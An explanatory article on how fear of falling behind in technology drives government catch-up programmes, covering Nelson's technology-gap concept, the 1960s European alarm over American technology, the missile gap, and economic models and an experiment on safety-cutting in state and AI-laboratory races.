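# Fear of Technological Backwardness and Risky Catch-up Races

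## What does it mean for a country to be technologically behind?

Fear of technological backwardness is the belief that one's country is falling behind others in a technology on which its wealth, defence or independence depends. Governments that share this belief often fund programmes to catch up, as West European governments did repeatedly in the second half of the twentieth century. They built up computer makers to compete with the American company IBM, developed airliners and rockets to match American ones, and in the 1980s funded computing research in response to Japan. In the 2020s European leaders have expressed a similar worry about falling behind the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI).

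Some of these programmes risked large sums of public money, and critics say others endangered lives or weakened rules that protect the public. Whether the fear is to blame depends on three things: whether the country really was behind, whether the fear of being behind changed what the government did, and whether the changed policy did harm. The answer to one doesn't determine the others, since a government can fear a gap that doesn't exist and still fund something useful, or correctly identify a gap and waste a lot of money trying to close it.

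### Technology gaps and investment gaps

*The Technology Gap* (Nelson, 1967) defines a technology gap as a lasting difference between countries in the ability to create and use new technology, beyond what differences in investment explain. Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote the paper for a conference in Turin at a time when many Europeans worried about their lag behind the United States. People often call a country backward because its workers produce less than workers elsewhere. Nelson thought this a poor test, since workers may produce less simply because they have fewer machines and less schooling. In that case, he argued, the remedy is more investment, which will bring better technology with it, and talk of a technology gap is "both unhelpful and misleading".

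A small invented calculation shows the distinction. Economists often assume that output per worker, y, depends on capital per worker, k, and on a remainder, A, which they call total factor productivity:

y = A × k^(1/3)

Suppose each worker in the leading country has eight times as much capital as each worker in the country behind it. The cube root of eight is two, so the leader's workers would produce twice as much even if A were the same in both countries, meaning there was no technology gap. If they produce three times as much, capital explains a factor of two and a factor of 1.5 remains. Only that remainder could be evidence of a technology gap, and part of it may still come from unmeasured investment, such as on-the-job training.

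Output per hour, the simpler measure, can easily mislead. According to *Rewiring Europe's Productivity Framework* (van Ark, 2026), an hour of work in 2025 produced about $102 of output in the United States and $81 in the euro area, and the gap had grown from $9 to $21 in seven years. (The amounts are in 2024 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.) But the same data put Germany at $91 in 2018, above the American $88, and hardly anyone took that for a German lead in technology. Van Ark attributes much of Europe's shortfall to the slow spread of new methods among firms and to weak investment in intangible assets such as management quality and digital skills. Nelson wanted to keep weak investment out of the definition, and the slow spread of methods is closer to what he had in mind.

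Until shortly before Nelson wrote, most economists thought that differences in capital and natural resources fully explained differences in output per worker. The standard models built on this idea then failed several tests. Growth in capital, even including education, could not account for the growth of output over time. The United States, the country richest in capital, did not specialise in exporting goods that needed a lot of it. And differences in capital per worker explained no more than half of the differences in output per worker between countries. Newer research on trade suggested that the models had missed a lag in the spread of new products. American firms exported products that other countries did not yet make in quantity, and the other industrial countries later learned to make them and gradually pushed the Americans out of those markets. On this view, a leading country has to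 keep inventing to stay ahead.

From this Nelson drew a test with three signs, all of which have to be present:

- The leading country has higher total factor productivity, and not merely higher output per worker.
- It is a major exporter in technically progressive industries.
- The countries behind it adopt technology more than they invent it.

He thought the United States and Europe probably met the test in 1967, at least in many industries. The evidence was good on exports and adoption but thinner on productivity, where it rested largely on estimates by the economist Edward Denison. Denison found that capital, schooling and other measured inputs could not fully explain the American advantage.

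Nelson admitted that the American talent for invention came partly from past spending on scientists, engineers and laboratories. If that spending also counts as investment, the gap may shrink a good deal, and he saw no way to settle in principle where to draw the line. He instead called a gap meaningful if a country gets more technical progress than the resources it devotes to that purpose can account for, or if those resources bring society an unusually high return. The definition still leaves room for careful people to disagree about whether a gap is real, because they may count different things as investment.

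Half a century later, Sampson (2023), in *Technology Gaps, Trade, and Income*, built a model that puts a size on such gaps. Firms in it improve either by doing their own research or by adopting what others have found. The productivity of a firm that does research, θ, grows at the rate

g = ψ × B × (θ/χ)^(−γ) × l^α − δ

Here ψ is the firm's own talent for research, B the efficiency of its country's research system, l the number of its research workers, χ the stock of knowledge it can draw on, and δ the rate at which old know-how becomes obsolete. Because γ is positive, a firm far below the stock of knowledge gets more growth out of the same number of researchers. Economists call this the advantage of backwardness. But knowledge spreads more easily within a country than across borders, which helps firms in leading countries. In the long run the two effects balance, so the follower grows as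 fast as the leader and the gap neither closes nor widens.

Sampson fitted the model to 25 rich economies and estimated that if all of them did research equally efficiently, wages in the average country would rise by about 20 per cent relative to American wages. By his estimate, technology gaps account for a quarter to a third of the variation in wages among these countries, and for around 15 per cent of the variation in real income per head, assuming that research efficiency makes no difference in services. The model describes a long-run equilibrium, so its results are of little use for judging a technology that is changing quickly. Still, they suggest that the gaps are large enough to worry about, though most of the difference in income between rich countries has other causes. The gaps also vary greatly by industry. They are among the largest in computers, machinery and chemicals, and smallest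 in mining.

### Living standards, military power and autonomy

Europeans in the 1960s tended to treat the American technological lead as a single problem with a single solution. Nelson insisted on separating its economic and military effects, because a lead that doesn't harm a follower's income can still be a very serious problem for its army.

A country's weapons technology, above all its nuclear weapons technology, has to be judged against that of a possible enemy. A small missile force that could get through last year's defences may be worthless against next year's, so a government that wants an independent deterrent has to keep paying for research. In the economy, by contrast, when American firms spend heavily on inventing, other countries get most of the results later and cheaply, by copying or by buying licences. Nelson thought the licences were probably a bargain in most cases. He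 wrote that it may be galling to follow, but that a country that does so could find it "desirable to have a progressive leader".

Autonomy is a country's ability to decide for itself without needing the consent of a foreign government or company. It can fall even as incomes rise. Suppose a country's banks and factories produce 100 units of output a year with computers made at home. They switch to better imported machines, and output rises to 110. Incomes rise, but the last domestic computer maker closes. The foreign supplier's government can now threaten to stop deliveries, which would cut output to 90 until the country found a replacement. Even if deliveries never stop, the country has lost autonomy, because the threat alone gives the foreign government a say in its affairs.

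On income alone, keeping the old computer maker in business would be a poor bargain here. It costs 10 units in every normal year and saves 10 in a year without deliveries, so it pays only if deliveries fail more than half the time. Many Europeans whom Nelson met agreed that buying American aircraft and computers would be far cheaper, provided they could count on reasonable terms. They still wanted to be able to build their own, because that ability would help them get reasonable terms and protect them if the world changed. Nelson granted that this was a strong economic argument, though not a conventional one. He also thought that Americans could fairly accuse Europeans of overvaluing independence and underestimating its cost. Productivity statistics cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about how much autonomy is worth.

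A country can also adopt foreign technology without accepting foreign owners. Japan adopted American technology quickly and well while deliberately keeping American-owned companies out. Such a policy protects control over domestic firms but does not remove the need for foreign parts, patents or machines.

### An old fear

The American lead was far older than the alarm of the 1960s, which owed much to a surge of American investment in Europe. Nelson found all three of his signs in the late nineteenth century. American factories used more machinery per worker than British ones. If that had been the only difference, capital should have earned less in America because it was more plentiful relative to labour. But it seems to have earned more. The best American railway bonds tended to yield over 5 per cent when British government bonds never yielded more than 3.5. The railway bonds were somewhat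 riskier, so the comparison is imperfect, but British capital was flowing to the United States rather than the reverse. In 1899 machinery, chemicals and vehicles made up about a third of American manufactured exports, against about a fifth for Germany and Britain. European firms were also adopting American methods.

Some Europeans were already alarmed. Nelson quotes an 1897 letter that could pass for a speech of the 1960s or the 2020s. In it, Count Goluchowski, the foreign minister of Austria-Hungary, warned of "disastrous competition" from overseas that could bring Europe into "gradual decay". He predicted that the twentieth century would be "a century of struggle for existence in the domain of economics", and said the nations of Europe had to stand together to survive it.

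Goluchowski's warning is weaker evidence of a fear of *technology* than Nelson's use of it suggests. The British weekly The Spectator reported on 27 November 1897 that the warning came at the end of a speech to the Delegations, the joint parliamentary bodies of Austria and Hungary. Goluchowski had given no details, and journalists were already arguing over whether he meant America, Asia or a customs union of the British Empire. The Spectator guessed that he meant cheap grain and meat from overseas, followed closely by cheap manufactures. It doubted that governments could do much about the competition and advised Europe to bear it patiently. The warning shows a fear of being overtaken, but American machines may have had little to do with it.

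Countries that lead in technology worry too. While Europeans thought they were lagging behind the United States, Americans felt they were being robbed of their lead. In 1915 the American economist Frank Taussig, whom Nelson also quotes, described a fear, often raised before committees of Congress, that a German firm would buy one American machine, copy it, run it with cheap labour and sell the product back to the United States.

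### From fear to race

Goluchowski's warning is an example of a laggard narrative, a public account in which a country is falling behind and must act quickly or lose prosperity, power or independence. Such accounts became routine in science policy after the Second World War. In *Making Science, Technology and Innovation Policy*, Godin (2009) found a common plot in the documents of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares its members' economies. The OECD names a new development, predicts great rewards for the countries that lead and decline for those that do nothing, presents statistics as evidence, often as rankings, and then recommends policies. The weaknesses of the statistics tend to appear in footnotes and appendices, where they do not affect the conclusion. Godin counts the OECD's early work on technology gaps among the cases where the statistics could not prove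 the claim. A laggard narrative may still be true, but it can persuade a government long before anyone has checked Nelson's three signs.

A few months after the Turin conference, Nelson's *Big Technology, the Technology Gap, and a Dangerous Policy Pitfall* (1968) warned an audience in Washington that the idea that it is dangerous to let another country get ahead, which made sense for weapons, was spreading to civilian technology. His example was the supersonic airliner, whose supporters on both sides of the Atlantic relied largely on the argument that the other side was building one or planning to. He would have preferred to spend the money on problems such as smog, traffic and the cost of housing. The kind of programme he feared is a catch-up race, in which a rival's lead, rather than a need at home, sets the pace or the goal. Real programmes usually mix the two motives, which makes the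 label hard to apply, but how a government responds when the rival slows down or gives up is a good clue.

Such a race creates several kinds of risk, which fall on different people. Financial risk is the chance of losing public money, and taxpayers bear it. Safety risk is the chance of physical harm to passengers, workers or bystanders. Regulatory risk is the chance that a government weakens or delays protective rules so that its firms can move faster. This may cause harm years later or not at all, and any harm is much harder to trace than a crash or a bankruptcy.

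The table gives the main cases, with the kind of risk most at issue in each.

| Date | Feared leader | Programme | Kind of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s to 1970s | American and West European aircraft makers | Early jet and supersonic airliners | Safety |
| From 1962 | United States | Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner | Financial |
| 1960s and 1970s | United States | European computer makers to rival IBM | Financial |
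| From the late 1960s | United States | Airbus airliners | Financial |
| From 1973 | United States | Ariane space rockets | Financial |
| 1980s | Japan | Public programmes of advanced computing research | Financial |
| 2020s | United States and China | European public investment in AI | Financial |
| 2026 | United States and China | The AI Omnibus, an EU law that postponed some duties under the EU's AI Act | Regulatory |

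## Why would being behind make a government take more risk?

A government that is behind in a civilian technology can often wait because, as Nelson argued, it can usually copy or license the leader's inventions cheaply. Waiting is harder to accept when the first country to master a technology would gain power over the others. A competitor may then want to use the technology before it knows how to do so safely. This creates a shared risk, since if something goes wrong, the harm can reach the other competitor and countries that took no part.

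Formal models of races are most useful for showing when falling behind makes rushing attractive. They leave out most of what goes on inside a real government, so they cannot prove that fear caused any particular decision.

### A race between two states

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes two states that compete to be the first to deploy a powerful new technology. The race runs in rounds until one state wins or a disaster occurs. At the start of each round, both states can see how much each knows about the technology. Each then decides whether to wait, deploy a modest version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A more powerful version brings a better chance of winning but a greater chance of disaster.

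Each state may learn more between rounds, partly by luck, so the laggard can catch up with the leader or even overtake it. States have a reason to wait, because a state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without danger.

A disaster harms both states equally. Losing the race is also bad, though never as bad as a disaster, and it is worse the more hostile the two states are to each other. Britain would lose little if the United States were first with a new weapon, whereas Russia might find the same outcome intolerable.

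Stafford and colleagues find that a lagging government cuts corners if its rivals are very hostile and it is not far behind. A narrow gap can then be more dangerous for everyone than no gap, because a laggard that catches up can compete with a version of the technology that it understands better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, it holds back unless it catches up, and a country that is far behind tends to give up.

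### A worked example

A single round is enough to show the logic. The numbers below are illustrative and describe no real race. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to a country, a disaster costs it 300, and a win by its rival costs it E, which stands for enmity. A country not far behind has a 10 per cent chance of winning if it is careful. If it hurries, its chance of winning rises to 35 per cent, but there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster. In all other cases the rival wins. The country can expect:

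careful: 0.10 × 100 − 0.90 × E = 10 − 0.90E

hasty: 0.35 × 100 − 0.10 × 300 − 0.55 × E = 5 − 0.55E

Haste is better when 0.35E is greater than 5, or E is above about 14. Even mild hostility meets this condition. The same calculation gives very different results for a leader and for a distant laggard.

| Position | If careful | If hasty | Gambles when E exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | wins 90%, rival wins 10% | wins 88%, disaster 10%, rival wins 2% | 400 |
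| Close laggard | wins 10%, rival wins 90% | wins 35%, disaster 10%, rival wins 55% | about 14 |
| Distant laggard | wins 0%, rival wins 100% | wins 1%, disaster 10%, rival wins 89% | about 264 |

A country in the lead has little to gain from haste, since it will probably win anyway. It would take the risk only if it thought a rival's victory would be worse than a disaster. A country far behind has almost no chance of winning whatever it does. Haste lowers its rival's chance of winning by 11 percentage points, but it raises the chance of disaster by ten points and the country's own chance of winning by only one. The gamble therefore makes sense only to a country that thinks losing is almost as bad as disaster.

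The close laggard's choice to hurry hurts the leader far more than it helps the laggard. If E is 50 and the leader values the outcomes in the same way, hurrying raises the laggard's expected result from −35 to −22.5 but lowers the leader's from 85 to 7.5. The laggard has no reason to count that loss, and even less reason to count the harm to countries outside the race. The example holds the leader's behaviour fixed, but in the full model a leader that expects a reckless move may also hurry, hoping to finish before the laggard causes a disaster.

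Many public programmes risk money rather than a catastrophe, which changes the calculation. Suppose failure ruins only the country that gambled, and its rival then wins. The country now loses both the 300 and E. The close laggard's threshold rises only a little, from about 14 to 20, but the distant laggard's rises from about 264 to 2,900, and the leader never gambles. A country far behind that still pays for an expensive race has probably either misjudged its chances or wants something other than victory, such as jobs or the autonomy that Nelson's European acquaintances valued.

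Stafford and colleagues find that making the riskiest technologies safer may do less good than expected, or even harm, if competitors are not yet using them, because it encourages their use. Economists call this risk compensation. In the example, a close laggard with E at 10 stays careful. Suppose researchers cut the chance that haste ends in disaster from 10 to 8 per cent, and the rival wins whenever disaster is averted as a result. Haste is now worth 5.3 to the laggard and care only 1, so the laggard gambles, and the actual chance of disaster rises from zero to 8 per cent.

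### Ignorance or progress as the source of danger

In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a laggard is dangerous because it knows too little about the technology it is using. In several models from 2026, the danger comes from progress itself. They assume a common hazard, a disaster that would ruin every competitor and whose probability depends on how far the technology has advanced. The competitors in these models are firms, but the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China.

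*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop a technology until they decide to stop for good. Only the more advanced firm's technology affects the chance of disaster, so a firm that is catching up adds no danger until it takes the lead. Each firm compares the growth in its profits with the chance of losing everything. If another month of work would raise all its future profits by 2 per cent and carry a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If the chance of disaster is 3 per cent, the firm prefers to stop only if its rival stops too. If the rival continues, the danger remains, and a firm that stops merely gives up its share of the profits.

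At that point the two firms have a common interest in stopping, but whether they do depends partly on how quickly each can see that the other has stopped. They stop if each can see this at once, but if each finds out very slowly, there are outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. Trust also matters, because a firm that thinks its rival would never stop has little reason to stop first. Better monitoring can even make things worse for a while, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped first.

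In Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down, pause and restart. A safety threshold rises at a steady speed, and danger arises only when the most advanced firm goes beyond it. Both firms race when the risk is low and hold back when it is high, and in between either pattern can persist. Under restraint, the leader goes a chosen distance beyond the threshold, then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. Here too the firm that is behind always races, but this adds no danger because the leader has already reached those levels. Restraint is harder when progress is hidden, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

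Whether a country rushing to catch up endangers anyone depends on the technology. If the leader's experience makes the technology safer for everyone, catching up may be fairly harmless. If each country has to learn from its own mistakes, the one behind can cause accidents that the leader already knows how to avoid. A country that learns from its rival's published failures poses a risk somewhere in between.

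*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the danger of a race in which three equally placed AI laboratories compete for a commercial prize. Each takes into account only part of the danger that its speed creates for everyone. They get through a critical period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing power used for research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 per cent. If only one laboratory held back, the others would slow down only partly, and much of the benefit would be lost.

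These figures are less informative than they look. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would race at that speed. When he sets the danger of full-speed development at 25 per cent instead of 75, competition for the prize accounts for a smaller share of the excess risk. Because all three laboratories start level, a country that is behind can learn little from the model.

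### What players did in an experimental race

If people behave as the models assume, players who are losing a race should take more risks, at least while they can still win. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested something close to this with paid volunteers online. Each volunteer played a company racing against one other. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more straight away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, far more than any single round paid.

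The winner could still lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. In the 60 per cent group, a winner who had played unsafe half the time ran a 30 per cent risk. One player's unsafe choices could not cause a setback for the other. Only players who won or tied faced the risk, so someone sure to lose could play unsafe without risking a setback. This gives an incentive to play unsafe to the same players who would give up in the model of Stafford and colleagues.

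The experiment built on a model from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), in which some players begin safely and then copy their rival's last move to avoid falling further behind. When one big prize dominates, the model divides races into three zones according to the chance of a setback. If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, as in the experiment, everyone is better off taking the risk when that chance is below about 33 per cent. Above about 78 per cent, players learn to be safe without help. In between, they would all be better off safe but tend to play unsafely. By this reasoning, players facing a 90 per cent chance of a setback should have been more careful than those facing 60 per cent.

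Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered this hypothesis, meaning that they recorded it before collecting the data, but they found no difference between the two groups. They also found no support for their other preregistered hypothesis, that a player's general taste for risk, measured in a separate task, would predict unsafe choices. They added the 10 per cent group afterwards, and it behaved differently from the others. Their regressions suggest more unsafe play in that group, as one would expect, although they wrote the opposite in a caption.

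The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers chose after the main tests had failed. It covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. When both players had just chosen safely, each extra step ahead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of an unsafe choice. This result is barely statistically significant when the analysis accounts for each player's first move (p = 0.048), and not significant when it doesn't (p = 0.113). For players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated relationship was reversed, and in a simpler version of the analysis, players further ahead were, if anything, slightly more reckless. One reason may be that unsafe moves put players ahead in the first place, as winners played unsafe more often than losers.

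In the main regressions, the rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. A player's odds of choosing the unsafe option were roughly twice as high after the rival had made an unsafe move. But in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, a player's own last move mattered more, and the effect of the rival's last move narrowly missed statistical significance. All the regressions explain only a small part of the variation in players' choices.

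So the experiment offers fairly good evidence that one player's recklessness makes others reckless, but weak evidence that falling behind does so by itself. It is also a poor guide to how a cabinet would behave, because the players were volunteers competing for small sums over about ten rounds.

### Misjudging the gap

The players in the experiment could see exactly how far behind they were. Governments often have to guess. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, built a model of what the guessing does. Each state has a research capability, x, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety takes effort away from the race, so the state's performance is k = x − s. State i beats state j with probability

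P = e^(m × k_i) / (e^(m × k_i) + e^(m × k_j))

The winner then uses the technology, and disaster follows with probability 1 − s. The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.2 in performance, a state wins about 55 per cent of the time if m is 1 and about 98 per cent if m is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety greatly raises a state's chance of winning.

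When states learn how capable a rival is, those that discover a wide gap compete less, while those that discover they are close cut safety drastically to win. On balance, the race is safer when both sides' capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except when small leads are highly decisive.

Close races look worse in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model than in Stafford and colleagues' model, where catching up could make a hostile laggard more careful. This is largely because Stafford and colleagues let a state wait and learn, so two states that are level can each hope to win safely later. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, each state chooses its safety level once and has no chance to wait. Which model is more realistic depends on how much time governments think they have, and people who argue that their country is behind usually insist that it has very little.

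A country that is ahead can still harm itself by overestimating its rival. In the worked example with E at 100, a leader that knows its position expects 80 from being careful and 56 from being hasty, so it is careful. If it wrongly believes that it is a close laggard, it expects −80 from care and −50 from haste, so it hurries. It thinks it has improved its prospects by 30, but it has made them worse by 24 and created a one-in-ten chance of a shared disaster where there was none.

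During the race for the atomic bomb, American and British leaders feared that Germany, where scientists had discovered nuclear fission, would build one first. According to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. They continued their research but never turned it into a large industrial programme. The leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American effort, did not know this and still feared a German bomb, not least because the physicist Werner Heisenberg was working for Germany.

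The United States sent a special unit, the Alsos Mission, to find out how close Germany was to an atomic bomb. In November 1944 the unit captured papers in Strasbourg that proved, in the words of its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, that Germany "did not have atomic weapons" and was far behind in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his remark that this was eight months before the first American test.

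Some of the scientists had worried about a disaster that would harm all sides. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and he urged the government to wait for more calculations. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, but Emery-Xu et al. report that some unease lasted until the test. They believe that uncertainty about Germany's progress helps to explain why speed took priority over caution. They also quote Albert Einstein, who had warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that such bombs were possible. Einstein later said that he would have "done nothing for the bomb" if he had known that the Germans would fail.

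The fear clearly helped to start the programme, but it cannot fully explain it. Work continued after the Strasbourg discovery, and Germany had surrendered by the time of the test in July 1945. The United States was still at war with Japan and had spent enormous sums, and its leaders had other uses for the bomb in mind.

### The missile gap

The American "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 is better documented, because the intelligence services later had to explain their mistake. In the second half of 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States, and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans concluded they were falling behind in the most important weapon of the age. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), based on an internal review from 1968, officials estimated in December 1957 that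 the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

The Soviet Union actually had only two ICBMs in place at the end of 1960, and its first had gone on duty that January, according to Greg Thielmann's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, published by the Arms Control Association. The United States had its first ICBM ready in September 1959 and was never behind in the number deployed. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack*, a secret American estimate from 1963, concluded that the Soviet Union had set up only four launchers for its first type of ICBM, not counting those at its test range.

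| Date of estimate | Date it was for | Soviet ICBMs or launchers estimated | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | mid-1960 to mid-1961 | 500 | 2 missiles at the end of 1960 |
| Early 1960 | end of 1960 | 36 | 2 missiles |
| February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | about 4 launchers |
| September 1961 | September 1961 | 10 to 25 | about 4 launchers |
| September 1961 | mid-1963 | 75 to 125 | 105 to 120 launchers in October 1963 |

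The sources differ on some of the early estimates, but every version was far too high. Thielmann, who supplies the figure of 36, attributes the estimate of 500 to the Air Force and gives the CIA's first estimate as 100.

The analysts could follow Soviet test flights, but they had no good way of watching factories or searching a vast country for launch sites. They decided that the lack of evidence for missiles did not mean there were none. They expected a large force because they knew what the Soviet Union could build and how useful such a force would be to it. In fact, the Soviet leaders seem to have decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of the first ICBMs, which were cumbersome, and to wait for a better model. According to the CIA review, the analysts would have preferred to give no numbers, but American defence planners needed them.

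New evidence in 1961 showed that there was no missile gap. That September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 long-range launchers, though the head of Air Force intelligence held out for about 50. The same estimate confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe, so the threat to America's allies was real. The analysts' forecasts improved a great deal once they had good evidence, as the last row of the table shows.

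It is hard to tell how much the error changed American policy. The United States already had strong reasons to build missiles, and some of the money went into making its forces less vulnerable to a surprise attack, which would have been sensible anyway. The error's effect on political debate is much clearer. During his 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy told a television audience that the Soviet Union would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s.

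### What the models leave out

These models all treat a competitor as a single player with clear goals, but during the missile gap, people in Washington had different interests in the estimates of Soviet missile strength. Thielmann points out that the Air Force stood to benefit from high estimates, and that the Democrats gained politically from repeating them. He does not claim to know their motives, and both may have been sincere. But people who benefit from belief in a gap have less reason to check whether it exists. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, reinforced that belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power.

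The models also treat enmity as fixed, whereas politicians argue about it. In the worked example, a speech that persuades voters to set E at 20 rather than 10 is enough to make a country that is slightly behind gamble instead of being careful, even though the technology has not changed. A speech that persuades a leading country that it is behind can increase its risk-taking even more.

The people who decide also do not always suffer the consequences. A minister who expects to leave office before anything goes wrong might count a disaster as a loss of 100 rather than 300. If the state were a close laggard, that minister would gamble at any level of enmity. If it were a distant laggard, the level of enmity at which the minister would gamble would fall from about 264 to about 82. Domestic politics can thus make a distant laggard reckless when the theory predicts surrender. Emery-Xu and colleagues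 partly address this by considering how the type of political regime affects risk, but their basic model still treats each state as one player.

Some models of technology races also leave out money. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, for instance, assumes that development has no direct cost and that a firm can pause whenever it likes and resume later without penalty. A government that pauses an aircraft or computer programme has to answer to the workers it lays off, the firms it has encouraged to invest and any foreign government it has partnered with. It may carry on for their sake long after it has stopped believing it can win.

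## How did Europe come to fear American technology in the 1960s?

A few years after Americans feared a missile gap with the Soviet Union, many West Europeans came to fear the technology of their main ally, the United States. In late 1964 President Charles de Gaulle of France sent the members of his government a study warning that Western Europe had to adapt to the scientific revolution or risk "economic and political subjugation" by the United States. De Gaulle thought that without suitable measures France would become a relatively underdeveloped country in a world of scientific superpowers, according to *European disunion and the technology gap* (Gilpin, 1968).

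One of his grievances shows what he meant by subjugation. Time magazine's *The Technology Gap* (1967) reported that France could not sell its Caravelle jet airliners to China because they contained so much American electronic equipment that an American law against trading with the enemy applied to them. France had recognised China's Communist government in 1964, but it still needed American consent to sell it an airliner.

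### What the politicians proposed

In November 1966 the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, proposed a European technological community, in which countries would pool their science and laboratories. Britain was trying to join the six-member European Economic Community (EEC), after de Gaulle had vetoed its first application in 1963. The Spectator's *Europe* (1966) reported that French officials took the new proposal very seriously because they saw it as proof that Wilson really meant to join. When members of Parliament asked what he would do next, he promised only to seek other governments' views during his coming visits to EEC countries, according to Hansard (1966), the record of parliamentary debates.

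The Italian foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, wanted a ten-year "Technological Marshall Plan", named after the American aid programme that had helped rebuild Europe after the war. He took the idea to the EEC and then to NATO, whose ministers agreed in December 1966 to study how to take it further. The EEC planned a special session on the technology gap for February 1967. The Financial Times called for controls on American investment. France had already tried such controls, but relented after several American companies built their factories in Belgium or Germany instead.

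President Lyndon Johnson set up a committee under his science adviser, Donald Hornig, on 25 November 1966 (LBJ Presidential Library, *NSAM # 357*, 1966). Johnson said many Europeans were sure that a technological gap existed but agreed much less about its nature, causes and remedies. Basil de Ferranti, who ran a British computer company, called the committee "a clever public relations gimmick".

The State Department's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1967) set out Washington's aims. The United States wanted to counter the belief that it was responsible for the technology gap, and to turn European worry into closer European cooperation, preferably with Britain inside the EEC. It did not intend to give away American technology through anything like a Marshall Plan. The American diplomats also believed that Europeans were deliberately using the gap to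 win more public money for science.

Wilson's conduct suggests that the fear was also useful in bargaining for British entry. In a November 1967 speech, transcribed in The National Archives, he said that the widening gap "will not wait for negotiating timetables" and that work on European technology had to go ahead alongside the entry talks. Two weeks later de Gaulle vetoed British entry again. In December, according to Hansard (1967), Wilson told Parliament that further technological collaboration was "inescapably linked" with progress towards membership, and maintained that he had made this clear in the November speech. The State Department had noticed months earlier that the British did not want new institutions that would weaken technology as a lever for joining. Wilson may have sincerely feared the gap, but he was not willing to tackle it separately from membership.

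### Alarming and reassuring figures

American companies sold three-quarters of the computers in Europe, by Time's count. They also accounted for a third of European car sales, and in France for 70 per cent of sewing machines and 90 per cent of synthetic rubber. Yet American-owned firms had no more than about 5 per cent of total business in any European country. Europeans worried because that 5 per cent was concentrated in industries they expected the future to depend on.

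The research figures looked even worse. Nelson put American spending on research and development in 1962 at roughly four times that of all Western Europe, including Britain. The United States had only about three times as many scientists and engineers, so part of the gap reflected higher spending per researcher rather than more research. Most of the gap was in aircraft and missiles, atomic energy, and electronics. By 1966 the American total had reached $23.3 billion, of which the government supplied $16 billion, mostly for defence, aerospace and electronics. The remaining $7.3 billion was only about a quarter more than the European total of some $5.8 billion. This comparison favours Europe, whose total includes government money, but it shows how much of the fourfold lead came from American government spending.

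Payments for patents were just as lopsided. The United States paid Europe $45 million a year and received $251 million. But $251 million was only about 1 per cent of what Americans spent on research. Much of that research was military and of no use to a European manufacturer, and American firms also profited from it through exports and subsidiaries. Even so, the comparison partly supports Nelson's view that licences were usually a bargain.

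Trade figures were the most reassuring evidence for Europe. Between 1950 and 1960, North American exports of manufactured goods to Europe rose by barely 50 per cent, while European exports in the other direction roughly tripled. Europe's economy was growing quickly, and until shortly before the alarm, slow American growth had been the focus of attention. The United States was also losing export share in the industries that economists considered technically progressive.

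| Industry | American share of exports, 1951 | American share of exports, 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical machinery | 36% | 26% |
| Other machinery | 44% | 34% |
| Transport equipment | 37% | 25% |
| Chemicals | 34% | 32% |

Most of the gains went to European countries and Japan. In the early 1960s, many American scientists and officials feared that Europe was catching up and blamed this for the United States' worsening trade position. Nelson was puzzled that the reading list for the Turin conference, held only a few years later, included nothing about that debate.

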